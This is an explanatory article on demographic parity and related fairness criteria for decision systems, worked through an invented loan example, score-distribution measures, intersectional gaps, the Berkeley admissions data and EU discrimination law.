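# Demographic parity and its variants: how the criteria differ and when they disagree

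## What the criteria compare, with a loan example

Demographic parity is a criterion of algorithmic fairness, the study of when decisions based on statistical predictions treat social groups fairly. A decision system satisfies it by selecting the same share of people in every group. A bank that approves half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants meets the criterion for sex, even if its lending has other faults. The criterion does not depend on whether the people selected later repay their loans or do well in their jobs. Writers disagree about whether this is its main strength or its main flaw, and researchers have proposed several refinements that compare narrower sets of people or something other than selection.

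Since the 1960s, psychometricians have studied whether educational tests predict later performance fairly. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) mentions this work and catalogues the definitions of fairness that computer scientists have since proposed for lending, hiring, bail and similar decisions. Nearly all of these definitions use the same few quantities.

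### Decisions, scores and groups

A binary classifier is a rule that gives each person one of two decisions. The decision D is 1 if the system selects the person (grants the loan, offers the interview) and 0 if it does not. The decision is based on a prediction of some outcome Y that nobody can observe yet. In lending, Y=1 means that the applicant would repay and Y=0 that the applicant would default. With this coding, which Mitchell and colleagues also use for lending, a decision is correct exactly when D and Y agree. Other writers reverse the coding. Systems that predict default often treat default as the "positive" outcome, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in their textbook chapter *Classification* that this inverts the meaning of false positives and false negatives.

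Many classifiers first compute a score S, which estimates the probability of Y=1 from a person's features, and then compare it with a threshold c, so that D=1 if S ≥ c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a score of 0.7 can be accurate even though any one person either has the outcome or does not, as long as about seven in ten of the people with that score turn out to have it. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the rule that makes the fewest errors approves everyone whose probability of repaying exceeds one half. A lender that earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default should approve only applicants with S above 0.8, because its expected gain from an applicant, S − 4(1 − S), is positive only above that score.

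Fairness criteria add group membership, G. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects; in the United States these include race, sex, religion and disability. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes protected grounds from sensitive attributes, which many papers conflate. A protected ground is a legal category, and a sensitive attribute is the variable that represents it in a data set, where it may be missing, inferred or replaced by a proxy. There can be more than two groups, and a group can be an intersection, such as Black women.

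G matters even when the classifier is not given it as an input. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that many features, each weakly correlated with group membership, can together predict it with high accuracy. A bank can therefore delete the column for sex and still approve men and women at very different rates.

Some criteria also need a set L of relevant features, which are those that whoever applies the criterion judges to justify different treatment. In lending, these might include income or credit history. Other writers call them legitimate features, permissible traits, control variables or strata. The mathematics does not determine L. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) leaves the choice to the user. Grazioso and colleagues treat the choice as normative and compare it to the "objective justification" that European Union law requires when an apparently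 neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

### The loan example

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups and regards income as the only relevant feature. Income is either high or low. The figures are invented.

| Group | Income | Applicants | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay | Approved and would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
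| 1 | High | 600 | 480 | 420 | 390 | 30 |
| 1 | Low | 400 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | Whole group | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 2 | High | 300 | 240 | 255 | 220 | 35 |
| 2 | Low | 700 | 210 | 245 | 140 | 105 |
| 2 | Whole group | 1,000 | 450 | 500 | 360 | 140 |

A group's base rate, P(Y=1|G), is the share of its members for whom Y=1, whatever the classifier decides. The vertical bar means "among" or "given". Here the base rate is 60% in group 1 and 45% in group 2, and the whole difference comes from income. In both groups, 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income applicants would repay, but 60% of applicants in group 1 have high incomes, compared with 30% in group 2. The base rate is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 for group 1 and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 for group 2.

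The table contains decisions but no scores. That is enough for most of the criteria, because they depend only on how often each combination of D, Y, G and L occurs, not on how the bank reached its decisions. Mitchell and colleagues call such definitions "oblivious". Only a criterion about benefit also needs a figure for what each decision is worth to the applicant.

The example is much easier than real lending in one respect, because it specifies which refused applicants would have repaid, and no real bank can observe that. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem as selective labels. A lender's records show repayment only for people who received a loan, and a model trained on those people may do badly on the rest. A bank can count its approvals without knowing Y, and it can eventually find out how many approved applicants repaid. But to calculate what share of all creditworthy applicants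 it approved, it has to estimate how many creditworthy applicants it refused.

Even the repayments on record may be a poor measure of creditworthiness. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities that historically relied more on informal lending, so data from formal banks understate how reliably their members have repaid loans. In the invented table, Y is correct by assumption, so bad data cannot explain any conflict between the criteria there.

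### Four rates

Merging the two groups gives a single table of decisions against outcomes, which statisticians call a confusion matrix.

| | Would repay (Y=1) | Would default (Y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (D=1) | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Refused (D=0) | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,050 | 950 | 2,000 |

Four rates from this table recur throughout the literature on fairness:

- The selection rate, P(D=1), is the share of all applicants whom the bank approves: 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%.
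- Sensitivity, P(D=1|Y=1), is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank approves: 810 of 1,050, or about 77%. Its other names are true positive rate and recall.
- The false positive rate, P(D=1|Y=0), is the share of future defaulters whom the bank approves: 190 of 950, or 20%.
- Predictive value, P(Y=1|D=1), is the share of approved applicants who would repay: 810 of 1,000, or 81%. Its full name is positive predictive value, and computer scientists often call it precision.

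Sensitivity and predictive value are easy to mix up because both count the same 810 people. Sensitivity divides them by everyone who would repay, and predictive value divides them by everyone the bank approved. The false positive rate is also easy to confuse with the false discovery rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by all those predicted to have it. On the loan figures, that would be 190 of 1,000, or 19%. Mitchell and colleagues follow the usual practice and call this quantity the false discovery rate. The two rates differ by only one percentage point in the loan example, but they can be very far apart. A medical test that flags 100 of 10,000 healthy people and 10 sick ones has a false positive rate of 1% and a false discovery rate of 91%.

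All four rates depend on the threshold. When a bank raises it, the selection rate, sensitivity and false positive rate fall or stay the same, because the bank approves fewer people. Predictive value usually rises, because the applicants the bank no longer approves have the lowest scores of those it approved before. A bank that adjusts one group's threshold to change one of these rates will therefore tend to change the others too.

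### From rates to criteria, and what people call them

The main fairness criteria each require a rate to be equal across groups, but they differ in which rate. Two such rates are a group's selection rate, P(D=1|G), and its sensitivity, P(D=1|Y=1, G).

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Other names in print |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | Statistical parity, independence, group fairness, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking, disparate impact |
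| Conditional demographic parity | Selection rate among people with the same L | Conditional statistical parity |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | True positive rate parity |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | Separation, error rate balance |
| Predictive parity | Predictive value | Positive predictive value parity |
| Utility-based parity | Average benefit from the decisions | Utility-based fairness |

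The last column is long because researchers have never agreed on names for the criteria. Demographic parity has the most names, including "equal acceptance rate" and "benchmarking", which appear in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), and "disparate impact", which appears in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software library for measuring fairness. "Group fairness" and "disparate impact" are best avoided as synonyms. The first is also the name of the whole family of criteria that compare groups, and the second is a concept in American discrimination law, which a statistic can resemble without being the same thing.

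Mitchell and colleagues complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in 2020, and the terminology was not much more consistent by 2026. Grazioso and colleagues looked at decisions with more than two possible results, such as credit tiers, and found weakened versions of equalized odds called "multi-class equal opportunity", "overall accuracy" and "max loss discrepancy".

In statistics, a "marginal" figure is one taken over a whole group without regard to other variables. The name comes from the margins of a table, where the totals appear. In the loan example, the whole-group rows are marginal because they combine the two income bands. "Marginal demographic parity" is therefore plain demographic parity, and the adjective only distinguishes it from a conditional version. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) uses the word in this sense when discussing a model's internal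 representations of people. It distinguishes a marginal requirement, that these representations have the same distribution in each group as a whole, from a "class-conditional" one. The marginal requirement implies demographic parity.

"Marginal" also has two meanings that don't refer to whole groups. In work on discrimination in police searches and medical treatment, a marginal case is one at the decision threshold, such as an applicant whom the bank only just approved. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) uses this sense when it defines fairness in "marginal outcomes". In *Marginal Fairness*, Huang and Pesenti (2025) call a decision, in their case an insurance premium, marginally fair if small changes in a protected attribute don't affect it.

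"Sensitive demographic parity" and "value-based demographic parity" are not standard terms, and each has two natural readings. "Sensitive" normally describes the attribute that defines the groups, but every criterion in the table uses such an attribute, so this meaning does not distinguish between them. The label could instead mean parity that is sensitive to relevant features, which is conditional demographic parity. One reason to want such a criterion is that, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out, an algorithm can satisfy ordinary demographic parity without responding to permissible traits, or to any data at all. The label could just as well mean equality in sensitivity, which is equal opportunity.

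"Value-based" is similarly ambiguous. If the value is what a decision is worth to the person who receives it, the phrase describes utility-based parity, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) develops by attaching a weight to each combination of decision and outcome. If it is predictive value, the phrase describes predictive parity, which *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) also lists as positive predictive value parity. That reading stretches the term "demographic parity" considerably, since predictive parity compares outcomes among selected people and does not directly limit how many people the system selects from each group. The following sections use the published name for each of the four readings.

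## Demographic parity: equal selection rates across whole groups

A decision system satisfies demographic parity for two groups when

P(D=1|G=1) = P(D=1|G=2).

In the loan example, the bank approves 50% of each group, so it meets demographic parity exactly, even though 140 of the approved applicants in group 2 would default, compared with 50 in group 1.

The equation holds exactly when D and G are statistically independent, so demographic parity is also called "independence". Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. Here, an applicant from group 1 has a 50% chance of approval, and so does an applicant drawn at random from all 2,000. With more than two groups, independence means every group's selection rate equals the overall rate.

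An observer can also check independence by comparing the group makeup of the approved applicants with that of all applicants. Group 1 makes up half of all applicants and half of the 1,000 people approved. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines statistical parity in these terms, requiring the people who receive a given decision to have the same demographics as the population as a whole. Equal approval rates imply equal refusal rates, so the condition holds for both decisions or for neither.

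The criterion entered computer science around this time. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, studied training data that contain an unjustified link between an attribute and the label, for instance because past decisions were biased. A classifier trained on such data reproduces the link, so they looked for accurate classifiers whose predictions are independent of a chosen binary attribute, and tested two ways of building them. Dwork and colleagues were more sceptical, pointing out that a system can satisfy statistical parity between groups while treating particular individuals in a blatantly unfair way. Their own principle was that a system should treat similar people similarly. They proved that this guarantees roughly equal selection rates only if the groups are similar in the ways that matter for the decision.

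### Difference, ratio and the four-fifths rule

Real selection rates are almost never exactly equal, so auditors measure the gap between them, commonly as a difference or a ratio. The difference is the highest selection rate minus the lowest, and is 0 under parity. The ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest, and is 1 under parity. Fairlearn computes both for any number of groups. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, give the usual pass marks as a difference no greater than a chosen tolerance or a ratio of at least 0.8.

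The two measures can rank the same pair of lenders in opposite orders. Suppose two other banks each receive 1,000 applications from each group.

| | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 600 | 500 | 10 points | 0.83 |
| Bank B | 50 | 20 | 3 points | 0.40 |

Bank B is closer to parity when measured by the difference in approval rates, but Bank A is closer when measured by the ratio. To equalise its rates, Bank B would need to approve 30 more people from group 2, and Bank A would need to approve 100 more. But an applicant from group 2 is less than half as likely to be approved as an applicant from group 1 at Bank B, compared with five-sixths as likely at Bank A.

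The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Bank A refuses 40% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, a ratio of 0.80. Bank B refuses 95% and 98%, a ratio of 0.97, so Bank B is closer to parity when refusals are counted. The difference between the two groups' rates is the same size for approvals and refusals.

When a system selects very few people, the difference in selection rates between groups is bound to be small. Jeremy Kun's blog post on statistical parity contains an example based on census data. In his data, the share of men with salaries of at least $50,000 is 19.6 percentage points higher than the share of women. Kun tests a deliberately silly classifier that predicts a high salary only for people whose country of origin is India. It selects men at a rate about 0.31 points higher than women, and Kun concludes that it has no significant gender bias. However, it selects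 only 0.31% of people overall. The women's rate cannot be higher than that, so the classifier selects women at no more than half the rate of men.

The common cut-off of 0.8 for the ratio is called the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule. It comes from American employment law, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal agencies adopted the Guidelines in 1978, as the law firm NT Lakis recounts in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. If an employer hires 60% of applicants from the group with the highest hiring rate, the rule flags any group with a rate below 48%. Bank A would pass this test and Bank B would fail. A bank in the loan example that could foresee every repayment and approved exactly the creditworthy applicants would also fail, because it would approve 60% of group 1 and 45% of group 2, a ratio of 0.75.

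Machine learning researchers often call a model fair if its ratio of selection rates exceeds 0.8, which Fairlearn's guide describes as a common misuse of the four-fifths rule. In employment cases, a ratio below four-fifths is only prima facie evidence of discrimination, enough to open a case. The court still needs proof of a causal link and examines the particular facts. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't protect an employer from legal action or show that its decisions are fair. The rule has no validity outside federal employment regulation, according to the guide.

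Even within employment law, the rule's future is uncertain. On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute against job discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations, effective July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind its own part of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

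### Scores: one threshold, the mean or the whole distribution

Banks change their thresholds. A bank with less money to lend next year will raise its threshold, and equal selection rates at the old one do not guarantee equal rates at the new one. Suppose the bank scores four new applicants from each group:

- Group 1: 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1
- Group 2: 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4

The mean score is 0.5 in each group. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves two of the four applicants in each group. With a threshold of 0.7, it approves one applicant from group 1 and nobody from group 2. At 0.3, it approves three from group 1 and all four from group 2.

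Demographic parity for scores can mean equal selection rates at one threshold, equal mean scores, or equal distributions of scores. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, calls equality of means "weak" demographic parity and equality of distributions "strong". Strong parity guarantees equal means and equal selection rates at every threshold. For a yes-or-no decision D, these definitions are equivalent because the mean of D is the selection rate.

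Equal means do not guarantee equal rates at any particular threshold. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give an example with five people in one group, four with scores of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and six people in the other, all with scores of 0.5. Both means are 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the model selects one of the five and all of the six. Equal rates at one threshold do not guarantee equal means either. In another of their examples, the scores are 0.35 and 0.55 in one group and 0.45 and 0.65 in the other. A threshold of 0.5 selects one person from each, but the means differ by 0.1, and a threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from one group and half of the other. (The paper gives this last gap as 0.67; it should be 0.5.)

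ΔDP, the measure that Han and colleagues want to retire, is the usual gap between groups, either in selection rates at one threshold or in mean scores. The gap in means can be zero even when a model treats the groups differently, as the selection rates of the eight applicants above show when listed at every possible threshold.

| Threshold | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 1 minus group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
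| Up to 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.4 | 75% | 100% | −25 points |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.9 | 25% | 0% | +25 points |
| Above 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A group's mean score equals its selection rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The difference in means is therefore the average of the last column, with each row weighted by the width of its range: −0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0. Group 2's advantage at low thresholds cancels group 1's advantage at high ones.

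Han and colleagues' replacement ignores the sign of each gap, so that gaps cannot cancel. Write F₁(t) for the share of group 1 with scores of at most t, and F₂(t) for the same share in group 2. The area between the cumulative curves, or ABCC, is

ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F₁(t) − F₂(t)| dt.

This is the average size of the gap in selection rates over all thresholds. For the eight applicants it is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. It is zero only under strong parity.

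The choice of measure changed how real models were judged. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult, a data set of 45,222 people from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000. They compared three kinds of network: an ordinary one, one penalised during training for the gap in mean scores, and one trained against an adversary, a second network trained to predict each person's group from the score. The table below shows the results for race, averaged over ten runs, with the last three columns in percentage points.

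| Network | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in mean scores | ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.54% | 19.27 | 20.03 | 20.03 |
| Penalised for gap in means | 85.31% | 14.18 | 0.81 | 10.79 |
| Adversarial | 80.03% | 3.89 | 1.62 | 2.60 |

The penalised network had the smallest gap in means of the three and lost almost no accuracy, but more than half of the original disparity remained when measured by ABCC. This is because its penalty included only the gap in means, so training targeted the means rather than the full distributions. The adversarial network came much closer to strong parity but lost 5.5 points of accuracy.

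Han and colleagues also propose ABPC, the area between the two groups' probability density curves, which ranges from 0 to 2. It seems less useful than ABCC. If nearly everyone in group 1 scored 0.20 and nearly everyone in group 2 scored 0.21, the curves would barely overlap and ABPC would be close to its maximum, although ABCC would be only 0.01. Something similar may have happened when they repeated the experiment for gender. Adversarial training reduced ABCC from 25.93 to 0.56 points but ABPC only from 98.62 to 87.92, with very large variation between runs.

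Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that checking selection rates at a few well-chosen thresholds cannot establish strong parity if the score can take infinitely many values, because the distributions can still differ between those thresholds. Strong parity holds if the rates are equal at every threshold.

### Parity only in the tail

Strong parity may also be more than a decision requires. A bank that will never lend to anyone with a score below 0.5 has little reason to equalise the numbers of people who score 0.1 and 0.2. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, propose to require parity only above a chosen value α. In the notation used here, their condition is

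P(S ≤ t|G=1) = P(S ≤ t|G=2) for every t ≥ α.

A stricter version also fixes the share of each group that falls at or below α. The condition is the same as strong parity if α is lower than every score, and has no effect if α is higher than every score.

The eight applicants above fail the condition for α = 0.5, because the groups differ at 0.7. Scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 in one group and 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 in the other would meet it. The bank could then use any threshold from 0.5 upwards and select equally from both groups. The mean scores would still differ, at 0.575 and 0.425, so parity in the tail does not imply even weak parity.

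Le Nhat and colleagues constrain only part of the distribution because some decisions affect only people with high predictions, such as which patients a hospital monitors intensively or which applicants get priority for subsidised housing. Forcing the entire distributions to match also usually makes predictions less accurate. They tested the idea on law students' grades, violent crime rates in American communities and house values in California. As they lowered α to constrain more of the distribution, the prediction error rose and the overall gap between the groups shrank. A user can therefore choose a point between no constraint and full parity.

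In a simulation, the method piled up one group's adjusted predictions at the threshold α and left an empty stretch just below it for the other group. Later lowering the cut-off slightly would therefore admit many more people from the first group and hardly any more from the second. This makes tail parity a poor choice where thresholds are likely to be lowered. Le Nhat and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen threshold or share can lead to unintended allocations or hide deeper inequities. They distinguish their proposal from "partial" demographic parity, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025. Partial demographic parity applies to a range of ranks, such as the top tenth of each group, instead of a range of scores.

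### Gaps at intersections

A system can satisfy demographic parity for each of two attributes and still have a large gap when the attributes are combined. Suppose each group in the loan example has 500 men and 500 women, and the bank's 1,000 approvals are distributed as follows.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 350 of 500 (70%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Group 2 | 150 of 500 (30%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
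| Both | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |

Audits by group and by sex both find equal approval rates, but women in group 1 have a 30% chance of approval and women in group 2 have a 70% chance. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) discuss this problem in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* as "fairness gerrymandering", a term from earlier work by Kearns and colleagues. They add that correcting predictions for one attribute can leave subgroups within it worse off.

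The obvious remedy is to treat each combination of attributes as its own group. If the bank approved the same share of all four cells in the table, its rates would also be equal by group and by sex, because each total is an average of its cells. Many tools don't do this. Bian and You found that most published fairness measures are defined for a single sensitive attribute, usually with two values, and that extending them to several attributes takes design work.

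Small sample sizes are harder to overcome. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would leave about two people in each. If every applicant had a 50% chance of approval, the approval rates of two cells of 500 people would typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance, and those of two cells of 20 by about 16. The 40-point gap in the table is far too large to be luck, but it would be much less conclusive in cells of 20. Fairlearn's guide adds that comparing more subgroups makes it more likely that at least one will fail by chance, and recommends statistical corrections for multiple comparisons.

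### Auditing without outcomes

To test for demographic parity, an auditor needs to know only each person's group and the decision they received. The test doesn't use later outcomes, so the auditor can run it on the day of the decisions and avoid the problem of selective labels. However, group membership can be hard to obtain because many organisations do not record it.

Ignoring outcomes is also an advantage when outcome records are unreliable. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity when biased or flawed measurement has made the labels untrustworthy. Kun similarly notes that if past discrimination has distorted the labels, a model that reproduces the discrimination will score well on accuracy, and a model that achieves parity will appear worse than it is.

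The same feature makes the criterion easy to game, because the bank can select anyone it likes within each group. If the bank kept its 500 approvals in group 1 but chose 500 people from group 2 by lottery, both selection rates would still be 50%. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Kun's retelling, a bank lends to a few members of a disfavoured group who are obviously unlikely to repay, so that it can later cite their defaults as a reason to discriminate. In "reverse tokenism", another example from Dwork and colleagues, the bank refuses an excellent applicant from the favoured group so that it can point to that person whenever someone from the disfavoured group complains.

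An auditor who looked only at selection rates could not tell the lottery from careful lending. Repayment records for the approved applicants would show the difference, because 90% of those in group 1 would repay, but only about 45% of those in group 2.

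## Conditional demographic parity: equal rates among people with the same relevant features

Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates only among people who share the same relevant features L. A decision system satisfies it for two groups when

P(D=1|L=l, G=1) = P(D=1|L=l, G=2) for every value l.

In the loan example L is income, so there are two equations to check. The bank's decisions fail both.

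| Income | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Group 1 minus group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 420 of 600 (70%) | 255 of 300 (85%) | −15 points |
| Low | 80 of 400 (20%) | 245 of 700 (35%) | −15 points |
| All | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0 |

At either income, an applicant from group 1 is 15 percentage points less likely to get a loan than an applicant from group 2, although both are equally likely to repay. An audit that compared only the whole groups would not detect this disparity.

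*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* opens with a table in which a lender approves half of all men and half of all women but favours men by 20 percentage points at each of three income levels. The paper concludes that the process appears to discriminate against women, provided that men and women with the same income are equally qualified. If they were not, the relevant features would have to include more than income.

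The bank can also satisfy conditional parity exactly but violate demographic parity. Suppose it instead approves 75% of high-income applicants and 25% of low-income applicants in both groups. It then approves 450 + 100 = 550 people from group 1 and 225 + 175 = 400 from group 2, so the selection rates are 55% and 40%. Their ratio is 0.73, too low for the four-fifths rule.

### Why the two criteria disagree

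A group's overall selection rate is the average of its rates at each value of L, weighted by how many of its members have that value:

P(D=1|G=g) = Σₗ P(D=1|L=l, G=g) × P(L=l|G=g).

For the bank's original decisions, this gives 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50 in group 1 and 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.50 in group 2. Group 1's higher incomes exactly offset its lower approval rate at each income level.

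The gap between two groups therefore has two parts. One comes from unequal treatment at the same income. Weighting each difference in approval rates by the average share of applicants at that income gives −0.15 × 0.45 − 0.15 × 0.55 = −0.15. The other comes from unequal incomes. Weighting each difference in shares by the average approval rate at that income gives 0.3 × 0.775 − 0.3 × 0.275 = +0.15. Demographic parity requires only that the two parts sum to zero, whereas conditional parity requires equal treatment at every income and puts no limit on the second part. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, who proposed the conditional criterion for machine learning, distinguished "explainable" from "illegal" discrimination in a 2013 article, though a court might not agree with their use of "illegal".

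If conditional parity holds and L has two values, the remaining gap between the groups' approval rates is the difference between their shares of high-income applicants multiplied by the difference between the approval rates for high and low incomes. In the second version of the bank's policy, that is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The gap is zero only if the groups have the same distribution of income or the bank approves people at the same rate whatever their income. Since the groups' incomes differ here, the bank can satisfy both criteria only by giving high-income applicants no advantage, for example by approving half of the applicants at each income level.

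With three or more income levels, two groups with different income distributions can have the same overall approval rate, because the differences can cancel. For example, if both groups have approval rates of 20%, 50% and 80% at low, middle and high incomes, a group split 40–20–40 across the three levels and a group split 20–60–20 would both have an overall rate of 50%.

When two groups have the same income distribution, a system that satisfies conditional parity given income also satisfies demographic parity, but the reverse is not always true. If half of each group had high incomes and half had low incomes, a bank could approve 80% of high-income and 20% of low-income applicants in group 1, but 60% and 40% in group 2. It would approve 50% of each group overall, which satisfies demographic parity, but it would violate conditional parity because the groups' approval rates differ at both income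 levels.

The overall comparison can favor one group even when every conditional comparison favors the other. If the bank raised its approval rates in group 1 to 72% and 22%, it would approve 52% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 overall, even though group 1's rate would be 13 points lower at each income. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

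### The Berkeley admissions figures

The best-known real case comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, its graduate departments received applications from 8,442 men and 4,321 women. They admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap much too large to be chance. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell looked for the departments responsible. Their 1975 article in *Science* reported significant bias against women in four of 85 departments and against men in six.

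The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments, such as English, that rejected most applicants of either sex, while men tended to apply to less competitive ones, such as engineering. The university later released figures for the six largest departments without naming them.

| Department | Men who applied | Share admitted | Women who applied | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
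| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women were admitted at higher rates than men in four of the six departments and at slightly lower rates in the other two, yet their overall admission rate was 15 percentage points lower. More than half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which admitted over 60% of their applicants.

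*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) compares men and women as if they had applied to the same departments, by weighting each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants. The weighted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, so women's 15-point deficit becomes a four-point lead.

The size of that lead depends heavily on the weights. Almost all of it comes from department A, where only 108 women applied, and the differences in the other five departments nearly cancel out. Weighting by the number of women who applied to each department instead makes both rates 30%. So the figures are good evidence that the departments' decisions were not generally biased against women, but weaker evidence that they were biased in women's favour.

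### Conditional demographic disparity as legal evidence

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a version of this comparison as standard evidence in European discrimination cases about automated systems. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, uses the makeup of the accepted and rejected groups instead of selection rates. Among people with the same attributes R, which correspond to a value of L here, they define

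- A_R as the protected group's share of those whom the decision favours
- D_R as the protected group's share of those whom it disadvantages.

There is a disparity against the protected group if D_R > A_R. The two shares are equal exactly when the selection rates are equal, so zero disparity at every R is the same as conditional demographic parity.

If group 1 in the loan example is the protected group, there is no unconditional disparity, because group 1 makes up 50% of both approved and refused applicants. Among people with high incomes, however, it makes up 62% of those approved and 80% of those refused. Among people with low incomes, the figures are 25% and 41%. The averages across the two income bands, weighted by size, are 42% of approvals and 59% of refusals.

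The Berkeley figures change in the opposite direction. Women were 32% of the people the six departments admitted and 46% of those they rejected. When Wachter and colleagues average over departments, women's shares become 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected.

They want courts to see these percentages rather than the result of a significance test, because a system that makes decisions about millions of people will produce statistically significant differences that are too small to matter. Like Fairlearn's guide, they warn about chance findings when an auditor checks many combinations of attributes. An investigator with a good prior reason to suspect a particular disparity should test for it alone. Otherwise, averaging over all the attributes is safer.

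Their legal argument starts from *Seymour-Smith*, a case before the European Court of Justice about a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. The Court said the best approach to such statistics was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the requirement with the same proportions for women. In this case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet it, and the Court found the difference too small to establish indirect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues call the full comparison a "gold standard" that the Court has not followed consistently. In *Gerster*, a case about promotion in the Bavarian civil service, the Court looked only at part-time workers, 87% of whom were women.

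Looking only at the people a rule disadvantages leads to an implicit test that Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance. The test treats a rule as discriminatory only if a protected group makes up most of the people who lose from it and a minority of those who gain. This works tolerably for sex, since women are about half of the population, but gives small minorities little protection. In a company with 100 white and 10 black employees, a rule that harmed all 10 black employees would pass the test if it also harmed at least 10 white employees. The Berkeley admissions would also pass, because women made up less than half of the rejected applicants.

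This is a strong case for comparing both sides, but it doesn't by itself support conditioning, because the Court in *Seymour-Smith* compared all men in the workforce with all women, which is ordinary demographic parity. To defend the conditional version, Wachter and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who sorts people by their attributes R, ranks the members of each protected group separately within each R, and takes the same top percentage from every list. They argue that this procedure treats the groups equally, and that any decisions that satisfy conditional parity could have come from it. The argument is sound if R is a proper basis for treating people differently, but it cannot establish that R is one.

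The stage at which a court conditions on a feature also affects who has to prove what. Under European Union law, a claimant first shows a particular disadvantage, and the other side must then justify the rule that caused it. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, stress that the party claiming a justification must prove it. If a court conditions on income before it decides whether there is a disadvantage, a bank that approves 55% of one group and 40% of another may never have to defend its use of income. Wachter and colleagues reduce this risk by letting judges choose the attributes, and they insist that their measure cannot establish whether a disparity is illegal.

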